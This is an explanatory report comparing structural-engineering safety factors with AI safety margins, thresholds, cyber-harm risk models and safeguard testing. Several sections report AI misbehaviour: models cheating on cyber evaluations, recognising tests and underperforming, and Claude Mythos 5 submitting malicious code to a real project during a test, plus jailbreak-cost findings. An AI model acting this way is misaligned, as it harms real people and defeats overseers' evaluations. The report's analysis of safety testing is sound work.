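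The extra analysis and review are worthwhile if they save 5% of the structure of a skyscraper, but would be far too expensive for a small shop. For an unusual building, the code may have no prescribed route. The performance route is therefore better for large or novel structures where qualified reviewers are available, and fixed factors are better for the great majority of buildings.

The performance route has become more standardised. Klemencic told ENR that "a lot of tears were shed" over early reviews in California, before guidelines made approval easier. But he also complains that the wind guidelines are too restrictive and amount to "enhanced prescriptive design with a different set of rules". Engineers have to give up some freedom so that reviewers can compare one project with another. PEER suggests that cities with many tall buildings appoint a standing advisory board to settle disputes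 and develop common criteria.

Modern Steel Construction suggested in 2010 that a later edition of ASCE 7 might make the performance goals primary and treat the prescribed factors as one accepted way of meeting them. The designer of an ordinary office would still apply the factors, but the committee would have to show that they met a published goal. The committee can already do this for collapse in earthquakes using P-695.

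## AI safety margins and risk models in use or proposed

No committee sets safety factors for AI models. The closest thing to a required margin is in the European Union, where developers can agree to leave a "safety margin" when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. Each developer decides how large its margin is.

### The European Union's safety margin

The margin comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code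 of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

A company that signs must look for systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities. For each one it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It also divides the risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached the highest. The company may go ahead with a release only if the risks are acceptable after it has added a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about three things:

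- the sources of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, since testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong before
- the safeguards, since people may get round them, switch them off or subvert them

The measure gives the EU's signatories a list but no number or formula. Structural engineers work from a similar list, with separate entries for the load, the errors in their models and the resistance. But a code committee gives each entry a coefficient of variation and calculates how much margin the entries require together.

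Companies can also express their risk estimates in words. The Commission's examples include a score of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" with "high" impact. If a company uses a four-level scale from low to critical and accepts moderate risk, the smallest margin it can add is one level, which means requiring a score of low. The size of that margin can't be compared with another company's tenfold margin on a calculated probability.

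Before release, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, details the margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' margins, and over several years it could collect a record that a committee might use to set a common margin. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports, so outside researchers may never see them.

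CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. This protection is only partial, because a company may revise its framework later if it records what changed and why.

The Code does let outsiders measure some of the inputs. After release, a company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can test both to check how capable the model is and how much the safeguards reduce that capability.

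### The developers' thresholds

Many AI companies also publish frameworks of their own, which set out how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite this count and compare the wording of the three main developers' frameworks, using versions published by April 2026. In shortened form, the thresholds were:

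| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many well-defended systems without human help |
| Biological weapons, lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |
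| Automated AI research | Twice the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Progress substantially faster than in the past | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

These thresholds determine when a company needs safeguards, but their wording does not specify how strong the safeguards must be relative to the capability that triggered them. A safeguard margin would specify this.

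The thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to compare because Google DeepMind's depends on the harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could cross one and not the other. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a cyber threshold but didn't define it, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026.

Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the difference between having a cyber threshold and not having one. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company without a threshold can still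 restrict a model, but outsiders cannot hold it to a prior commitment to do so.

Even a written threshold can be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers models that could significantly help groups, such as moderately resourced teams of experts, with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that many models already gave such help if the threshold was read literally. It considered this reading unrelated to the risks its policy was meant to address, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but it interpreted the threshold for its own model after seeing the test results.

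The three thresholds for automated AI research are easier to reconcile. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, as does progress at five times the normal rate for three months (4 × 0.25). Anterola and colleagues propose the five-times version as a common minimum and measure progress with an index of benchmark scores. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than the model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the five-times threshold, and amounted to about 0.6 of an extra year.

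Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation in a minute. It does not show whether AI caused the acceleration. It also lags behind events, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

### The White House commitments

The American agreement of September 2026 is less specific than any of these. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists its four points: internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, independent assessment, and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

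In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

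The January standards probably matter most, because an auditor needs something to audit against. The published timetable contains no threshold or margin, and each company's standards are internal. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had met its own standard, but not whether that standard was high enough.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues want to express all the misuse thresholds in one unit. They use expected harm, which for one type of attack is

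expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

One risk model of cybercrime starts from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For example, 80 million attempts a year to steal login details, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, come to $80 billion.

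The next step is to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if it were open to the public. For login theft, Anterola and colleagues assume 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. They do the same for the other nine types:

| Type of attack | Attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added attempts | Their success rate | Added harm, $ billion |
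|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login theft | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | 19.20 |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | 7.20 |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | 15.00 |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | 12.00 |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | 6.00 |
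| Unknown flaws in well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | 0.18 |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | | | 67.90 |

The total of $67.9 billion applies to public access. For other ways of releasing the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply each type of attack by a number that represents how much of the danger remains:

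| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | 135.8 |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| The company's own staff only | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

The multiplier for vetted users depends on the attacker. Identity checks would turn away most petty criminals, so their multiplier is 0.001. A hostile government could pose as a legitimate customer, so its multiplier is 90 times as high.

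Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion, a figure from California and New York laws that define catastrophic risks. The exposure under public access is $67.9 billion a year, so safeguards would have to cut it to about 1.5% of that level to reach $1 billion. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the legal figure is for damage from a single incident and theirs is a year's total of mostly small crimes.

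### How far to trust the result

Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative priors, meaning starting estimates that better data should replace, and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The worldwide total comes from outside research, and the 60% success rate for attacks on large firms comes from the simulated network. The researchers chose the other values and adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion.

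The conclusion about public access holds even if that total is much too high. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The conclusion about vetted users is weaker because nobody has measured the multipliers, and if they are a little over three times too low, the harm would pass $1 billion.

A more serious problem is that the model's test score hardly affects the estimated harm, as if a structure's design load barely changed with the measured load. The calculation uses the score only for the two types of attack on large firms. With GPT-5.5's score of 2 out of 10, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. For a model that failed every attempt, it would be $49.9 billion, and safeguards would still have to remove 98% of the exposure. Nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from simpler crimes, for which the calculation uses assumed, untested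 success rates.

The calculation also omits two effects, one that would lower the total and one that would raise it. First, AI can help defenders, especially against common crimes such as phishing. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Second, existing attackers could use the model too, but the calculation includes only additional attacks. If existing attackers' success rates rose to match those of the added attempts in the six types of attack where the latter are higher, they would cause about $97 billion of further harm.

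Estimates of the success rate for attacks on large firms also conflict. Multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, as Anterola and colleagues also do, gives 8.4% instead of 60%. At 8.4%, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Anterola and colleagues leave the difference as an open question.

The proposed minimum threshold does not depend on any of these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the whole network attack with a fixed computing budget and fixed supporting software. The threshold also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky result. But with the type of interval chosen, one success in any number of attempts meets this condition, so it gives no such protection.

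Other testers with access to the model and the simulated network could check this threshold, but nobody could yet enforce it. California's law, for example, penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared threshold.

### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no data on the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. For cybercrime, researchers can use breach reports and insurance claims to correct a bad estimate.

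Most tests of AI models measure knowledge, and the best models have reached the top of the scale on some of them. The tests poorly cover access to materials and practical skill, which are needed at the stages that stop most attackers. In Anthropic's trials of experts working with its models, participants scored 1.82 times the comparison level with one model and 1.97 times with a later one, close to the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the whole pattern may be noise.

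The companies already word the lower biological threshold similarly, so wording is not the main obstacle. Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence a threshold would need, chiefly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. In earthquake engineering, FEMA P-695 requires a larger margin when test data are poor, but it starts from a simulated collapse. Biological attacks have no comparable starting figure to which a committee could add a margin.

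### From a benchmark score to a step in an attack

The risk model behind this work comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, whose *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* appeared in December 2025. An analyst using it goes through six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, with a particular attacker, target and method.
2. Break the scenario into parts that can each have a number.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
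4. Choose benchmarks that bear on those parts.
5. Estimate how much a model with a given score changes each number.
6. Combine the numbers into an overall risk.

Anterola and colleagues took probabilities for one chain of steps from SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on small firms. The attacker has a 60% chance of getting into the network and then a 50% chance of running harmful software there. Five later steps have chances of 70, 65, 90, 85 and 80%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of completing the attack is

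0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

If a new model raised the success rate at the 50% step to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise by a fifth, to about 10%. Raising the 90% step to 100% would increase that chance by only a ninth. A benchmark result therefore matters more if it measures a step where attackers often fail.

Experts have to link the score to the probability. In a Delphi study, panel members give estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. SaferAI combines these panels with language models that simulate experts. A computer then draws random values from each estimate's range, many thousands of times, and produces a result such as a 10% chance that damage will exceed a certain sum. Anterola and colleagues skipped this last stage and used single values.

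SaferAI requires a benchmark to be relevant to the risk, to have been replicated by others, and to leave room for better models to score higher. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, no longer meets the last condition because the best models solve about 93% of it.

The method makes every assumption visible, so a critic can change one number and see the effect. Its weakest step is the one in which experts translate scores into probabilities. In SaferAI's cyber study, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of nine scenarios. Engineers can check a formula for concrete strength against hundreds of crushed specimens, but researchers have no comparable data on real attacks by people using models with known scores.

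### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

Other work starts with the safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The developer hires a red team, people who try to misuse the model as an attacker would, and records how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It enters this figure into a risk model, which estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much risk remains. The developer keeps testing after release. If the safeguards become easier to evade, the risk estimate rises and the developer can respond before the risk becomes unacceptable.

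Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful project. Without the AI model 1% succeed, and with its full help 2% do, so the unprotected model adds 10 successes a year. If safeguards make 900 of them give up on the model and use other means, the model adds one success, and the multiplier, in Anterola and colleagues' terms, is 0.1. If someone later publishes an easier way to bypass the safeguards and only 500 give up, the model adds five successes and the multiplier rises to 0.5.

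This method can measure the multipliers that Anterola and colleagues had to assume. It also shows that their 1.5% target is demanding, since safeguards that deter 90% of attackers would miss it by a wide margin.

The conversion from effort to behaviour is uncertain. A red team can measure how many hours it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how many attackers would give up after that many hours. Attackers may be less skilled than the testers, or more patient, and they can share what they learn. The developer chooses how to convert hours of effort into an estimate of how many attackers give up, so two companies with identical test results could report very different risks.

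### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

SaferAI's *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) compares how five older industries deal with this kind of uncertainty, namely nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed requirements, which rule out certain unacceptable events, with probabilistic estimates of the wider risks. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic combinations of failures are extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than about one in a billion flight hours.

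Structural design has the same mixture. Engineers use factors calibrated to a target probability of failure for ordinary loads. After the Ronan Point collapse, they also had to either tie panels together or check what would happen if a wall were removed, however unlikely that was.

SaferAI recommends a similar combination for AI. Fixed requirements are harder to set for AI because an aircraft designer can trace how one part's failure affects the others, while a developer trains a model as a whole and can't yet explain most of its behaviour in terms of its parts. Some fixed rules are still possible. For example, a company can decide not to publicly release any model that completes the simulated network attack, and an auditor can check whether it kept to that decision. Such a rule limits access to the model but does not guarantee how the model will behave.

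### Who sets the numbers and who can check them

| Approach | Who fixes the parameters | Who measures the inputs | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety margin | Each developer | The developer, with some outside evaluators | No; there is no common formula and the reports are confidential |
| Developers' own thresholds | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Seldom; many depend on internal tests and judgement |
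| White House commitments | Each developer | The developer and the auditor it hires | There is nothing to calculate yet |
| Rate of AI progress | Anterola and colleagues, from the companies' wording | Developers and benchmark organisations | Yes, with comparable scores |
| Simulated network attack | Anterola and colleagues | The UK AI Security Institute and developers | Yes, with access to the model and the network |
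| Expected cyber harm | Anterola and colleagues | For most inputs, nobody yet | The arithmetic, but not the inputs |
| SaferAI's method | A panel of experts for each scenario | Whoever runs the benchmarks | In part; another panel might give different estimates |
| Safeguard safety case | The developer | The red team and the developer | Only with the test records and access to the model |

The approaches that outsiders can repeat most easily, measuring the rate of progress and simulating a network attack, assess capability but not safeguards. The safety case measures safeguards, but each developer decides how to convert the measurements into a risk estimate. A building code committee would make that conversion once for everyone.

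## A trial calculation: fixed factors for AI safeguards

The scheme below uses the partial factor format to calculate a required margin from a capability score and a safeguard test. The inputs are invented for illustration, and no regulator or company has proposed the scheme. The calculation shows how large the factors would have to be, and which of the conditions that make factors work for beams also hold for AI models.

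Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, compared the safety measures around an advanced AI system to the factor of 3 that a bridge designer might apply to the strength of steel. Holtman treats such a factor as a sum of uncertainties. Steelmakers measure some of these well, such as the variation in their steel. Others are much harder to estimate, such as how wind and traffic can set a bridge deck swinging. Holtman expected the uncertainties in AI systems that learn from people to be even harder to estimate.

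### The rule

The scheme measures both sides in hours of attacker effort. The demand is the effort that a model's safeguards must withstand. A regulator publishes it in a table, and the developer looks it up using the model's score in a standard capability evaluation. The resistance is the effort that the safeguards did withstand when skilled testers attacked them under standard conditions. The safeguards pass if

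tested resistance / resistance factor ≥ tabulated demand × demand factor

Suppose that the evaluation is a simulated cyberattack, and that the regulator publishes this table:

| Share of the attack completed | Demand, hours |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 1 |
| 25–49% | 5 |
| 50–74% | 20 |
| 75% or more | 100 |

A model that completes 60% of the attack has a demand of 20 hours. With a demand factor of 3.4 and a resistance factor of 5.8, the design demand is 68 hours, and the safeguards must withstand about 390 hours of testing. If the testers get through in 200 hours, the design resistance is only 34 hours, so the model fails.

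*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a capability threshold be convenient to measure, correspond to a real threat, and leave experts in little doubt about whether a model has crossed it. It also recommends settling the threshold before testing, because a dispute over a result does more damage than a dispute over a design. The thresholds in the table are easy to measure and leave little room for disagreement about whether a model has crossed them. Their link to a real threat is weaker, because someone has to decide that a model with a score of 60% needs 20 hours of protection rather than 2 or 200.

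### How large the factors must be

Call the true resistance R and the true demand E. Suppose that both are lognormal, so that their logarithms follow the bell curve, and that their medians are the tested resistance r and the tabulated demand e. The safeguards fall short if ln R − ln E is below zero. The mean of this difference is ln(r/e), so the earlier formula for β becomes

β = ln(r/e) / √(σR² + σE²)

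where σR and σE are the standard deviations of the logarithms, or log deviations for short. Solving for the ratio gives the overall margin:

required r/e = exp(β × √(σR² + σE²))

A log deviation of 0.1 means about two-thirds of true values lie within 10% of the estimate. At 0.5, the same share lies within a factor of 1.6, and at 1.0, within a factor of 2.7. The table shows the margin for three levels of uncertainty and the test hours each would require for a demand of 20 hours.

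| Log deviation of demand | Log deviation of resistance | Margin at β = 3.8 | Hours required | Margin at β = 2 | Hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 47 | 1.6 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 19 | 390 | 4.8 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 378 | 7,600 | 23 | 450 |

The design-value method splits the overall margin of 19 into the factors of 3.4 and 5.8, using log standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6. Using CEN's fixed sensitivity factors of 0.7 and 0.8 instead would raise the overall margin to 23.

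The margin depends on β and the combined log deviation in the same way, so halving either one reduces the margin to its square root. Uncertainty matters more in practice because its plausible range is much wider. The combined log deviation in the table varies sevenfold, while the two values of β differ by less than a factor of two. The margin for β = 2 with the largest uncertainty is about ten times the margin for β = 3.8 with the smallest.

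A β of 2 is also a low target. It allows a 1 in 44 chance that the safeguards are weaker than the demand. If a regulator approved 20 models a year that just met this target, it should expect a shortfall about once every two years. A shortfall means that attackers can get through with less effort than the regulator thought necessary, which is not in itself a disaster. A regulator might accept that rate of shortfalls for common cybercrime, but would find it hard to defend for biological weapons.

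### What moves a capability score

The log deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 resemble the scatter in building materials. Evidence from AI testing points to much larger values.

One reason is that a score depends on how much computing the tester allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skill by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) raised this length for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. If demand were proportional to task length, the same model's demand would differ by a factor of seven between the two limits. The log deviation would be (ln 7)/2, or 0.97, if the two figures lay one standard deviation either side of the middle, and 0.49 if they lay two.

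But this difference is mostly bias, and a factor is a poor way to deal with a known bias. If attackers can afford 50 million tokens, the tester should allow 50 million. Suppose a regulator instead sets a margin of 19 to cover scatter alone and doesn't notice that demand is underestimated sevenfold. The real margin is then 2.8, β falls from 3.8 to 1.3, and the chance of a shortfall rises to about 1 in 10.

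A larger limit may still be too small. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tracked up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. Scores on some benchmarks kept rising well past the usual compute limits, but extra compute helped little on a medical benchmark. Newer models usually gained more at large budgets than older ones. A factor fitted to last year's models would therefore tend to be too small for this year's.

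The software around the model matters too. AISI spent two weeks improving a model's instructions and tools, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. In the trial scheme, raising a model's score from 68% to 78% would increase its demand from 20 hours to 100. That jump comes partly from the table's steps, which a regulator could smooth, but a skilled attacker could make the same improvement after the model's release.

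Scores can also be too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a loophole may lack the skill the task was supposed to measure.

Tests of behaviour have similar problems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. In a companion experiment, making the same questions open-ended instead of multiple-choice changed scores on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One way of splitting tasks between copies of a model made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on flattery and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so no single correction would suit both.

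Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would distinguish between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to show that combined scores are useless, but it gives a regulator no basis for relying on one. These benchmarks do not measure resistance to determined attackers, so they show what kinds of error to expect but not how large σR is.

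### Models that recognise a test

A steel specimen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Models can also deliberately underperform when instructed to. As of its first trends report, AISI had not detected a model doing this uninstructed during a test, but its detection methods were less accurate on complex tasks.

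A test in July 2026 showed that a model can also misjudge which parts of its surroundings are real. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual data transfers led staff to discover that models under test had acted against real people and organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged the code-hosting site GitHub to be "genuinely real". But the model appears to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the test.

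In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued this attack. In September, it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of the same kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such comparisons are hard to interpret if models can recognise a simulation. A model that attacks less often may be safer, or it may behave better only when it suspects a test, and repeating the same test would not show which is true.

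The worst case for the trial scheme is a model that shows less skill in the capability test than it really has, and more caution in the safeguard test than it would in use. The regulator would then underestimate the demand and overestimate the resistance together, although the formula assumes that the two errors are independent. With log deviations of 0.5 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between errors in these harmful directions, the required margin at β = 3.8 doubles from 19 to 38. If every model concealed its abilities in the same way, the error would be a bias, and its size could not be calculated from scatter.

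### Safeguard results from different testers

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They searched for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as ways past the safeguards that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost for those two. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models.

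This range reflects real differences between safeguards, which a useful test should detect. But the result for a single model also depends heavily on the tester, which is a problem for a fixed factor. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random attempts produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 385 of 500 expert-designed attempts. An attacker would need about 16 random attempts per success but only 1.3 expert-designed ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 56 and 2.2.

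If the random and expert results lie one standard deviation on either side of the middle, the log deviation is 1.25 for Grok and 1.6 for Gemini. These values are probably too high for a scheme that counts hours, because experts spend time designing their attempts. But the comparison suggests that a log deviation of 1.2 is realistic for resistance if each developer may choose its own testers. The two methods agreed closely on which models and fields were weakest, so rankings depend less on the tester than absolute strengths do.

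Results from Anthropic also depend on who does the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the filters that screen conversations with the company's models. Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A regulator who saw only the bounty results would have overestimated the filter's resistance to jailbreaks.

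Even the number of hours is uncertain. For an earlier bounty programme with 405 invited participants, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses usage logs and a survey to estimate a total effort of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the estimate is roughly lognormal, its log deviation is 0.25, already more than the 0.2 in the trial calculation's most favourable case.

Testers also have to decide which attacks succeeded. According to preliminary figures from Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI's automated grader missed 21 of the 61 successes that human labellers identified in biology. Missed successes make safeguards look stronger than they are.

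The combined evidence supports log deviations of about 1.0 and 1.2 for present practice, in which testers use different budgets, tools and methods. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 seem attainable if all testers follow the same procedure, but nobody has demonstrated them. The resulting margin is 378 for present practice and 19 for the shared procedure. For a 20-hour demand, a margin of 378 requires about 7,600 hours of resistance, more than the upper estimate for that entire bounty programme.

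### Conditions that hold for beams

A committee can calibrate factors for steel because mills produce similar steel year after year, but AI models change much faster. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when testers allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. At these rates, a demand table would soon need new rows. Safeguards also do not strengthen automatically as models improve. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its robustness, and developers' effort seemed to matter far more.

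Safeguard failures are also less independent than beam failures. When a beam fails in one building, similar beams elsewhere keep carrying their loads, but a published jailbreak can work against every copy of a model on the same day. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. On average one succeeds, and a hundred successes are practically impossible. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone publishes a method all of them can use. The average is still one, but either all 1,000 succeed or none do. A margin based on the average does not account for this difference, much as the check on a single wall panel did not reveal the risk at Ronan Point.

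Attackers can also choose among models. If ten equally capable models each just meet β = 2, and their errors are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one falls short. Attackers who find a weak one gain almost as much as if all ten were weak. A regulator concerned with total risk would therefore need to require a higher β of each model as the number of capable models grows.

Snow falls on strong and weak roofs alike, but attackers look for the weakest safeguard and learn from failed attempts. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target model, so their tests don't estimate resistance to such attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a discovery can reduce the resistance of many models at once, without any change in the models. However, defenders can fix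 a weakness within days, whereas the owner of a weak building may need months to reinforce it.

Developers adapt to tests as well. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list unlimited reruns among the ways a benchmark can lose its value. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with safeguards that work better on the test than against real attacks. Steel mills also aim to pass their tests, but making steel stronger in the testing machine usually makes it stronger in a building.

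Structural committees could compare their factors with decades of experience, but AI regulators could not check a target of β = 3.8 this way. If they approved 20 models a year at that target, they should expect one shortfall in about 700 years. At β = 2, they should expect four or five in a decade, enough at least to expose a badly wrong factor. Regulators could count these shortfalls without waiting for a catastrophe, because bounty programmes and independent researchers can show that safeguards gave way below the approved demand, much as inspectors after Northridge found fractured joints in buildings that had not collapsed.

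Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody knows which variables determine how an AI model performs on a safety test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI benchmarks with car crash tests. Engineers know which variables determine the result of a crash, so they expect a car that withstands one at 100 kilometres per hour to withstand a slower one. To show what can go wrong without such a theory, the researchers gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each in 20 slightly different wordings. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one it varied by 20%. All 11 were fairly small models that outsiders can download, so the results are weaker evidence about commercial systems with several layers of safeguards.

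They conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks to approve models before release, but test results do allow some prediction. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI found that when the time a skilled human would take doubles, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Engineers use many formulas fitted to test data in a similar way. But AISI's data points scatter widely around the trend and cover only two fields. The welded joints at Northridge also failed outside the range of the tests, even though structural engineering has far better theory than AI does. A demand table should therefore stop at the most capable models that testers have measured, and not extend the trend to the next generation.

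### Making the scheme workable

A standard test procedure would do the most to reduce the required margin. It would specify the token limit, the supporting software, the number of attempts, and the testers' skills and tools. Such a procedure can give consistent results even if it is unrealistic. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests, knowing that this understates what models can do, because without it the best models succeed too often for the test to compare them. Structural engineers accept a similar compromise when they test concrete cylinders, and they correct for it with a conversion factor. For AI, the conversion from the standard test to a real attacker would have to come from experiments that mostly have not been done yet.

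McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over a range of computing budgets instead of as a single score. The regulator could then read the demand off the curve at the budget it assumes an attacker has. To limit the cost, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would show when more computing no longer extends the range of tasks a model can do.

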